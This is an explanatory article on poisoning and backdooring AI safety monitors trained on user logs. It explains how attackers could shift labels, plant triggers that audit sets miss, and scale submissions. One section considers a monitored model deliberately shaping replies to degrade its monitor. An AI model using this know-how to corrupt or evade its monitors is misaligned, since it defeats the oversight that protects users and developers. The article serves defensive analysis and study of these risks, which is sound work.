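# Data poisoning of AI safety monitors trained on user interaction logs

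## What are safety monitors, and how do user logs become their training data?

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) and flags problems. Developers also call it a "detector" or "guardrail". Some developers train monitors partly on interaction logs, the stored records of users' prompts, the model's replies and any feedback the users gave. Anyone who can use the AI system can add to these logs, which creates a risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately places examples in the training data so that the trained monitor makes the errors the attacker wants.

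Monitors differ in what they look for. A hallucination detector flags statements that an AI system invented or that its source documents do not support. A misuse detector flags users seeking harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a weapon. A deception detector is meant to flag replies in which the model misleads its user or developer, for example by asserting something that it represents internally as false. These differences affect how useful logs are as training data. A reader of a transcript can usually tell whether the user asked for malware. Spotting a hallucination requires a fact-check, and deception is hard to label because a transcript does not show whether the model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one. Logs therefore provide plenty of text for every kind of detector, but labels that are both easy to produce and fairly reliable are available mainly for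 misuse.

Developers can build monitors as text classifiers, probes or LLM judges. A text classifier is a language model, often a small one, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to output a verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless". *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open classifier of this type with a training set of 86,759 items. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations at each word or word fragment by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the conversation and compares the average with a cut-off. The monitored model already computes those activations, so a probe adds very little computation. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a conversation and written instructions for grading it. A judge needs no training for the task, so poisoned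 logs do not reach it directly, but judges often supply the labels used to train classifiers and probes.

Companies combine these methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared probes with LLM judges on requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed nearly as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade, in which the probe classified the clear cases and the language model classified the uncertain 8%, did better than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google drew on these findings when it added misuse probes to its public Gemini service.

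### Error rates and the alarm threshold

Most classifiers and probes output a score, and the developer picks an alarm threshold, the score above which the system blocks a reply or sends the conversation to a reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. The table shows this trade-off with invented figures for 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

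| Alarm threshold | Harmful missed (of 100) | False negative rate | Harmless flagged (of 99,900) | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 5% | 1,998 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 15 | 15% | 200 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 40% | 20 | 0.02% | 75% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, but a reviewer has to read 22 alarms for each one found. Harmful content can be even rarer. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

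Developers therefore put most weight on avoiding false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using an error score that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public log. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial.

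To measure a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

### From log to training set

In an early example, OpenAI's developers published the whole process by which they turned user traffic into training data for their 2022 moderation system. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the sample with their current moderation model. They then selected some items for labelling at random, some because the model had scored them as probably harmful, and some because their scores were near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This selection gave them up to 22 times more harmful examples than they would otherwise have had.

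Human annotators labelled the selected items. In each category, OpenAI's auditors rechecked ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The team also split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Where scores contradicted labels, auditors checked a random portion of the disputed items, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. After release, the new model scored the next sample of traffic. Users therefore write the training examples, and the current monitor's scores help decide which ones the next monitor is trained on.

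Language models have since taken over part of the labelling. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label most of their synthetic data and had human annotators check 500 items. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts but only 82% of those for harmful replies. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail whose developers use a stronger judge model to label real traffic, then test changes on the labelled traffic.

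Developers use real traffic because the substitutes don't match it well. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public text datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were longer and often contained worked examples. Usage also changes over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that simple factual lookups on Microsoft's Bing Copilot fell from 62% to 49% of users' tasks between April and September 2024. New attacks appear in logs too. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that many users pasted exact copies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that circulated on social media. Users write all this text for free, in volumes that no developer could commission.

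A monitor trained without user logs can still depend on them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic conversations but used the WildChat log to set the alarm thresholds. If that log held an unusual amount of harmless text that scored high, keeping refusals at 0.1% would require a higher threshold, and the classifiers would miss more harmful content. They also name data closer to production traffic as a way to improve later versions.

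### What companies say about user conversations

The plainest statement that conversations train harm detectors comes from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The company told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that letting it use their chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It keeps chats for five years if users agree and for 30 days if they don't. The change does not cover commercial customers or developers who use Anthropic's API.

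Anthropic may still train on some conversations from users who decline. According to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*, it may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, confirms that this exception applies even after a user opts out. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from before the 2025 change, when users had to opt in to training, already contains the exception. Conversations can also enter training through ratings. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train models on it after removing the link to the user's ID. This protects privacy but also removes part of the example's provenance, the record of where it came from (account, time, channel and labeller).

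OpenAI is less specific. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, it says that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out, and that shared content improves safety as well as capability. OpenAI does not mention harm detectors there, so its 2022 moderation paper remains the clearer evidence. Neither company's statements give the share of any detector's training set that comes from users.

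### What an uncurated log contains

A log is uncurated when a developer adds it to a training set without checking who produced the entries or whether their labels are right. WildChat, a public dataset, shows what such logs look like. Zhao and colleagues collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's chat models to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Users did not need an account. The dataset contains about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Each conversation is stored with its text, the time, the user's country and state, browser details and a scrambled form of the IP address.

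WildChat has no trusted labels for harm. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic tools over it, OpenAI's moderation service and an open classifier called Detoxify. At least one tool flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. The researchers checked by hand the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many toxic messages. Detoxify flagged about one in twenty of the messages that OpenAI's tool had passed as clean.

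Those errors can carry over into other monitors. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard partly on 1,888 prompts from WildChat and a similar public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's moderation tool had labeled half of these prompts harmful and half harmless, and the team judged that they needed no further filtering or audit. The prompts make up only 2% of WildGuard's training set, but the logs had a wider influence because the team also extracted jailbreak tactics from them and used those tactics to rewrite thousands of synthetic prompts.

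A few sources can also fill much of a log. One jailbreak appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from just 211 users. In WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 such templates, which made up 39% of the data. One template, apparently from a chatbot for a gaming group, accounted for 200,698 conversations, or 6%. They also set aside 3,099 IP addresses that looked like shared networks, which were fewer than 0.2% of all addresses but produced about a fifth of the conversations. Most of the common templates seem to come from programs using a free service for translation or data extraction, and nothing suggests that their owners meant to corrupt the data. Even so, a monitor trained on a plain random sample would learn disproportionately from these templates.

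Some developers label examples by their source. Kramár and colleagues used random traffic from one Google service as harmless examples for their probes. This shortcut is reasonable where harm is rare and someone screens out the exceptions. Without screening, any attacks in the sample train the probe to classify attacks as harmless.

### A live system: Sangfor's guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, runs a guardrail that learns from its failures on customers' traffic within about a day. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the updating system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been in production since April 2026. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter text classifier, small by current standards, that labels each conversation harmful or harmless.

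SESG deals with jailbreaks of a new form, which wrap a familiar harmful request in unfamiliar language, and with harmful topics that the guardrail has never learned, such as coaching for gamblers. Sangfor's staff collect the new jailbreaks themselves, from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New topics come mainly from customers' complaints, but SESG also searches the traffic for them. It turns each conversation x into a vector φ(x), finds the ten nearest examples x′ in the current training set and averages their distances from x:

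s(x) = (1/10) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

A conversation close in meaning to the training data gets a novelty score s near zero. SESG keeps a conversation if its score is higher than those of 99% of the training examples, each scored against the rest of the training set. About 1% of the training examples would also pass this test, so a single high score is weak evidence of novelty. SESG therefore clusters the conversations it keeps and sends a cluster to staff only once it has at least 30 members. Staff decide whether the cluster represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise.

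Once staff have confirmed a threat, they write a description of what counts as harmful and attach at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 synthetic conversations, half harmful and half harmless. They imitate the examples if the threat is a new topic, but for a jailbreak they rewrite requests from an in-house pool of more than 100,000, which staff curated from production traffic and attack exercises. After automatic checks of the labels, the current guardrail classifies every synthetic conversation eight times. SESG keeps all the conversations that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a fraction of the others, for a total of about 50 to 70% of the batch. It then trains a fresh model on everything kept from this round and earlier ones. It releases the model if its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat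 and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

An update takes 16 hours, or 24 when the model needs a corrective round of training. About two of those hours are staff time, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the generating models wrote poor examples. After the guardrail was updated for gambling, the share of gambling requests it missed fell from 57% to 1.1%, and the share of harmless text on the subject it wrongly flagged fell from 18% to 1.5%. For role-play jailbreaks, the main problem was false alarms on harmless role-play, which fell from 67% to 1.7%, while misses stayed at about 2%.

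In this design, users influence how the guardrail handles a new topic through a few dozen examples, each of which is the basis for more than a hundred synthetic ones. A misleading example that staff accepted could therefore affect a whole batch. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation for this reason, and argue that it makes the loop "hard to poison". This is plausible because nobody can start a round without persuading a reviewer, and engineers can discard a bad round, since each version starts from the same base model. But their experiments measure how fast and how well the guardrail adapts, and include no attempt to poison it.

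### Poisoning and backdoors

A jailbreaker tries to get a request past a finished monitor, while a poisoner changes the examples that the next version will learn from. Poisoned examples also differ from the repetitive clutter in WildChat because the poisoner picks them for their effect on training. Researchers measure the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker supplied, or as a poison count, the number of those examples. A thousand poisoned examples are 1% of a training set of 100,000 but 0.1% of a set of a million. Collecting more data therefore makes a developer safer only if an attack's success depends on the rate rather than the count.

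Some attackers would want to make a monitor useless by causing false alarms. In the middle row of the table, the monitor raises 200 false alarms and catches 85 harmful conversations. If poisoning raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 5%, reviewers would face about 5,000 false alarms for the same 85 catches. Harmless users would have their requests blocked, and the operator would come under pressure to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, which would let real attacks through. This damage is hard to hide because anyone who tracks the share of flagged traffic will see it jump.

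Other attackers would want the monitor to miss chosen cases and otherwise work as before. They could plant a backdoor, a fault the monitor learns from poisoned data that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. Suppose one of the 100 harmful conversations in the table carries the trigger, and the monitor would otherwise have caught it. Misses rise from 15 to 16, and the false positive rate stays the same. Many developers test each new version on an audit set, a collection of trusted labelled examples that they never use for training. If the audit set doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoored monitor can score as well on it as a sound one.

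## Who could influence the training data, and how?

Users write the prompts in an interaction log, but the monitored model, outside websites, paid labellers and the developer's own staff also shape what a monitor learns from it. These parties differ in what they can change and what they know. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, cites a framework called FAIL, which describes attackers by their knowledge of the features the model uses, of the learning algorithm and of the other training examples, and by their leverage, meaning the features they can alter. Outsiders who attack a safety monitor usually have little of this knowledge, and their leverage is the text they can get into the log.

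### Users, competitors and websites

A single user chooses the prompts, can rate or report the replies, and can steer the replies without writing them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. The attack needs the model to give a chosen false answer about half the time. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 gave it in 43% of attempts and the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. The attacker then upvotes the answers they want, so having the model write the replies is only a weak safeguard.

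Users can see much less. They can observe only how the service behaves, for example whether it refuses a request. They do not learn whether the developer selected a conversation for training, what label it received or when the next version of the monitor will appear.

Someone with many accounts sees no more than this, but can submit far more text and make it look like the work of unrelated people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports, for example, that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network that resold access ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The companies wanted Claude's answers as training data for their own models, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they tried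 to poison Anthropic's. Part of the traffic would have been useless for poisoning anyway, because it came through the API, and Anthropic excludes API traffic from training unless the customer opts in or sends feedback.

A competitor has the same access as any other customer, but more money and expertise, and a commercial motive. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned data can make a misuse classifier block most harmless questions that mention a chosen company's chatbot. The paper also describes an attacker who makes a rival's service unreliable in one subject, such as molecular biology. The developer is less likely to notice an attack with a narrower target. A competitor that builds its own monitors could test such an attack on them first, though it would still have to guess what the rival's training set contains.

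Some outsiders can influence the training data without an account. AI agents read web pages, and a developer that logs an agent's sessions also logs what it read. In a simulation in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), text planted on web pages entered the recorded sessions of a browsing agent, and a smaller model trained on those sessions acquired a backdoor. The backdoored model also completed more tasks than one trained on clean sessions, so the contaminated data looked useful. A website's owner controls the page but not which agents visit it or what their users ask for. The experiment trained an agent, but a monitor trained on the same sessions would take in the same text.

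### Labellers and employees

Paid labellers, unlike users, decide whether an example counts as harmful. However, they do not usually choose which examples they receive, and they see only a small part of the training set. If the developer rechecks a sample of their work, a labeller who falsifies many labels runs a high risk of being caught. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning web pages.

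An employee with access to the pipeline could do more. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) warns that insiders could bypass verification or manipulate the curation of training data. An insider might also know which examples the developer holds back for testing, and so avoid changes the tests would catch.

*SAFER* (2025) shows how much this kind of knowledge can help. It tested reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of replies and score a language model's replies during training. The researchers used the reward model's internal features to find the choices that mattered most for safety, then reversed a small share of them. Reversing 5% made the model clearly worse at judging safety but left it about as good at judging ordinary chat. Outsiders could not select choices this way, because they can see neither the choices nor the model's internals.

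### The monitored model

The monitored model writes the replies in every conversation. It does not select the conversations used for training or rate its own replies, but its style can affect the labels, and a monitor trained on labels affected this way would learn to react to tone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted LLM judges' preferences by up to 98%. In another, models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but was deliberately wrong, and safety classifiers classified it as actually harmful.

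All of this can happen without the model intending to affect the monitor. Deliberate poisoning would be harder, because the model would have to know or guess that its replies will train a monitor, work out which replies would do damage, and produce them consistently across conversations it may not remember. Evaluators now test whether AI models can recognise which training examples would damage a monitor. Even if a model has that ability, its success would depend on the labels, which other systems or people normally assign.

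### Who sets the labels?

Most outsiders control the content of training examples but not their labels. This limits them because the simplest way to make a monitor miss attacks is to train it on harmful examples labelled as harmless. If a user submits an obvious attack and the developer has competent reviewers, the attack becomes a correctly labelled training example. How much this protects the monitor depends on where the labels come from. The table compares four sources. The last is pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses about unlabelled examples that the developer then uses for training as if they were correct.

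| Source of labels | How an outsider can affect them | What limits the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Writes ambiguous or misleading text | Reviewers follow set instructions, and auditors can recheck their work |
| LLM judges | Writes prompts or elicits replies that sway the verdict | The outsider may not know which judge or grading instructions the developer uses |
| User feedback | Rates or reports its own conversations | The developer decides how much a rating counts |
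| Automatic pseudo-labels | Adds examples that mislead the model's guesses | The outsider cannot see the model's scores or most of the other data |

User feedback is the most exposed of these because the outsider supplies the label directly. A developer can instead treat a thumbs-down as a reason to send the conversation to a reviewer, not as a label of "harmful". The user then influences which conversations are selected, but the reviewer sets the label.

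LLM judges are less exposed, but they still read text that the attacker writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels, on replies that five attack methods drew from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers had used another automatic judge to select replies that looked harmful, which made the sample harder than an ordinary log. Most judges would presumably do better on everyday traffic, but a poisoner would aim for hard cases. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) also found that changes to a model's output could fool judges of the kind used in guardrails.

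Human reviewers are harder to sway, at least when the categories are clear. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rechecked 90 of its hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Reviewers are also slow and expensive, so developers use automatic labels for most of their data.

When a model assigns pseudo-labels, an outsider can sometimes influence an example's label without touching that example. The model guesses labels for new examples partly from their similarity to others, so a series of planted examples can lead it step by step to a wrong guess. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) did this to image classifiers with control of 0.1% of the unlabelled data. Earlier attacks that used correctly labelled examples for the same purpose needed about 1% of the labelled data. Labelling by source, as Kramár and colleagues did with random traffic, can be even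 more exposed, because an attacker's prompts that escape screening are labelled harmless without the attacker having to mislead a model.

Correct labels do not rule out poisoning. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) shows that a data supplier can plant a backdoor while providing only correctly labelled examples of a single class and knowing nothing about the model, the training process or other suppliers' data. Huang and colleagues assume similar limits for an attacker on a misuse classifier, who can submit jailbreaks but cannot change the harmless examples or any labels. Each jailbreak must also pass a check that it is harmful. A language model then wrote variants of each jailbreak, and the pipeline labelled all of them harmful. The attacker interfered with the writing of these variants to get unsuitable text into the training set under a harmful label. As a result, the classifier blocked harmless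 requests and missed real attacks.

### Estimating how many submissions an attack needs

An attacker does not control whether the developer selects a submission, but a rough estimate of the number it would need takes only three quantities:

expected poisoned examples = submissions × selection probability × synthetic expansion

Synthetic expansion is the number of training examples the developer makes from each selected item, and equals 1 if the item is used as it is. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 training examples from a billion logs, and an attacker wants 250 of them to be poisoned, which is the number of documents Souly and colleagues used to backdoor language models during pretraining. If the developer draws uniformly, each log has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so the attacker needs 250 × 10,000 = 2.5 million submissions. The table shows how this number changes when selection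 favours the attacker's items or the developer expands them. The last column assumes a single account that makes 100 submissions a day.

| Selection | Probability per submission | Expansion | Submissions needed | Time for one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500,000 | 68 years |
| Favours the attacker's items 22 times | 0.22% | 1 | about 114,000 | 3 years |
| Favours them 100 times | 1% | 1 | 25,000 | 250 days |
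| Favours them 100 times | 1% | 3 | about 8,300 | 83 days |

The 22-fold case is the largest gain that Markov and colleagues reported for their selection method. A hundredfold preference can arise because harmful content is rare. If 0.1% of a billion logs are harmful, there are a million harmful logs. A developer who wants half of the 100,000 training examples to be harmful must take 50,000 of that million, or 5%, which is 500 times the uniform rate. An attacker whose submissions are all among the harmful logs would then need only 5,000 submissions. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* repeats the company's exception for flagged conversations, which is a route of this kind because flagged conversations are drawn from a much smaller pool.

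The size of the pool matters just as much. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so a billion messages is less than ten hours of traffic. If a developer drew 100,000 messages uniformly from a full year at that rate, the attacker would need to send more than two billion messages. For a large service, uniform sampling alone makes the attack impractical for almost anyone, but it also gives the monitor very few harmful examples to learn from.

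Selection can also limit the influence of an attacker who floods the log. Markov and colleagues grouped their selected samples by certain metadata and weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. Under this rule, a group with 100 times as many samples counts only 10 times as much. An attacker would have more influence if it spread its submissions over many groups, provided it could find out how the developer defines them.

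Expansion is the hardest factor to estimate. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each jailbreak produced three training examples on average, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to supply about 1% of a training set of 6,000. They describe their poisoning rates as upper bounds because the interference with the variants did not always work. Sangfor's system can keep roughly 65 to 95 synthetic conversations for each example its staff accept. If all of these carried the poison, three or four accepted examples would yield 250 poisoned conversations. But some might well lose it, since a model that rewrites an example can drop whatever made it harmful to the monitor, so the expansion factor should count only the variants that keep the poison.

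The uniform-case estimate is also an average. If the developer selects each submission independently, an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of at least 250 poisoned examples needs about a tenth more submissions than that estimate. The right target for a monitor may not be 250, since Souly and colleagues' figure comes from models trained on web documents.

These numbers seem achievable, judging by known campaigns. Moonshot alone held 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek, the smallest of the three, held more than 150,000. An attacker with 24,000 accounts would need about 104 submissions from each to reach 2.5 million. Account limits can make this harder, and Anthropic traced all three campaigns, one of them while it was still running. The uniform case therefore requires a large organisation willing to risk exposure, but one patient person could make the number of submissions in the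 last row of the table, if the hundredfold preference really applied.

### Is the threat realistic?

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on poisoning often takes the attacker's access for granted. Developers keep their training data private, filter web text for safety and quality, and supervise the people who write and label examples for later stages of training. Even if an attacker gets examples into the data, further training can dilute or overwrite what the model learned from them. Anthropic, which collaborated with Souly and colleagues on their study, argued when announcing the results that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into a training set, and less by the number of examples they need. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to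 their examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

The access argument is weaker for monitors than for the large language models that He and colleagues had in mind. A developer that trains a monitor on user logs deliberately takes in data from outsiders, and it especially wants new attacks, which a poisoner would offer. The argument about later training is also weaker, because a monitor's training on labelled conversations is often the last stage before release, whereas a chatbot goes through several more stages after training on web text. Filtering and review are still obstacles. One of Huang and colleagues' attacks stopped working completely when they used a model built to resist planted instructions to write the variants. The share of harmless legal questions that the classifier blocked fell from 98% to zero. They expect stronger attacks to get past such models,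 but did not demonstrate one in that experiment.

A second objection is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants one harmful answer can reword the request until the monitor misses it. Presenting the request as a story, for instance, often worked against Kramár and colleagues' probe. Rewording takes minutes, whereas a poisoner must wait for the monitor's next version and may never learn whether the attempt worked. A lone user with a single request would therefore probably choose rewording over poisoning.

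Poisoning is more attractive to an attacker who wants lasting or repeated access. Developers can close an ordinary gap soon after they discover it, in Sangfor's case within about a day. A poisoned monitor can fail for every later user who knows the trigger, and the fault can survive new versions as long as the poisoned examples stay in the training set. An attacker could share or sell such access, which would justify a much larger effort. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms for a competitor's customers can't do so by jailbreaking, because it affects only the jailbreaker's own conversations.

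Keeping the selection of training data secret makes all these plans harder but does not rule them out. An attacker can submit more to make up for a low chance of selection, and can test the next public version to see whether its behaviour has changed. However, the attacker cannot easily tell why an attempt failed, and each new attempt makes it easier for the developer to notice a pattern.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a deployed language-model safety monitor, although people have deliberately misled earlier detectors such as spam filters. The experiments do not provide one, because Souly and colleagues state that they did not show a successful attack from start to finish, and Huang and colleagues worked with their own copy of a pipeline and, before publishing, told the developers they thought might be affected. The lack of cases is some evidence that such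 attacks are rare, especially clumsy ones that cause a visible jump in false alarms. It is weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because developers rarely publish their monitors' training data and investigators have little to report unless they see a backdoor triggered.

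## What happened to earlier detectors that learned from user traffic?

Spam filters, network alarms and malware detectors were learning from data supplied by outsiders long before anyone built a monitor for language models. Researchers have poisoned laboratory versions of all three. Attacks on working systems are less well documented, but Google has described several against Gmail, and McAfee found a suspicious surge of samples on a service that supplies training data for malware detectors. Chatbots that retrain on their conversations take in user text in a similar way, though they are not detectors.

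### Spam filters

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, learned from mail that its owner had sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It gave each word w a raw score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The filter smoothed these word scores, then combined the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a new message to classify the message as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

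Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an attacker who could only send mail that the filter would later train on. The attacker controlled the body of each message but not its headers, and the filter's owner always correctly labeled the message as spam. The attack messages contained a very wide range of ordinary words. Training on these messages raised the words' spam scores, so legitimate mail containing them began to look like spam to the filter.

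The researchers started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the Enron company's email. Adding 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, a later dissertation by team member Rubinstein, gives the figure as 40%. At either rate, most people would switch the filter off. But 1% understates the attacker's contribution, because the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training set.

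The formula shows why so few messages were enough. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 0.17. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, its score rises to 0.69. The same attack moves a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attacker therefore needs only to outnumber the clean messages that contain a particular word, so the attack messages can be a tiny share of the training set.

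Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends spam that contains them. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly and added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages differently.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter trains on it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool, trains one small filter with the new message and one without it, and counts how many more mistakes the filter makes when the new message is included. The defender repeats this five times and discards the message if the average increase in mistakes is large. In a trial with 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages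 of the broad kind, the method caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4.

The method failed against the narrower attack. The competitor's bid had not arrived yet, so no test message resembled it, and the attack messages looked harmless. The method also assumes that the existing pool is mostly clean, since the defender uses that pool to judge everything new.

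A second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

The paper's immediate effect on SpamBayes seems to have been modest. On the project's mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that the rejection scheme might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, later showed real emails that, like the attacks, were full of rare words and advertised nothing. The senders' intentions are unknown, and they may only have wanted to get past existing filters.

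Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, these groups supplied false labels and wanted the filter to miss spam. Their attempts show that organised groups will try to poison a deployed filter. Bursztein does not say how many accounts they used or how much extra spam got through, so his account does not show how well the attacks worked.

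Bursztein recommends three safeguards. Developers should prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for example by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. They should run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much the results change. They should not launch a classifier that fails on a "golden dataset", an audit set of known attacks and normal content.

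### Network alarms

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that watched an internet backbone for sudden floods of traffic. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns in how traffic on the network's links usually varies together. It raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic did not fit those patterns. Its operator retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any five-minute period the detector had flagged.

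The attacker wants to send a flood along one route without setting off the alarm. The attacker adds junk traffic to that route in the weeks before, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The method is sensitive to this because it looks for the directions of greatest variation. The researchers tested the idea on 2004 traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes between its 12 sites. They trained the detector on one poisoned week and simulated floods throughout the next.

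Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When an attacker added junk traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. This attacker knew only how much traffic was passing through their own entry point. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, and add junk anywhere raised the miss rate to 38%, but the researchers considered such an attacker unrealistic.

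They then spread the poisoning over several rounds of retraining. When the load on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Reaching the same miss rate in a single week took an increase in load of about 18%. At 15% growth a week, the detector missed more than 70% of the floods after three weeks.

The weekly clean-up did little to stop this. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15% it discarded much more at first, but after a month that share had fallen to about 5%, because the detector was filtering its own training data and had learned to accept the junk.

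The results for gradual poisoning come from simulated traffic because the real records changed so much over the six months that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady simulated traffic favours the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence of weakness. Slow poisoning would also be harder to notice in real traffic, where an operator could easily mistake it for an ordinary change in use.

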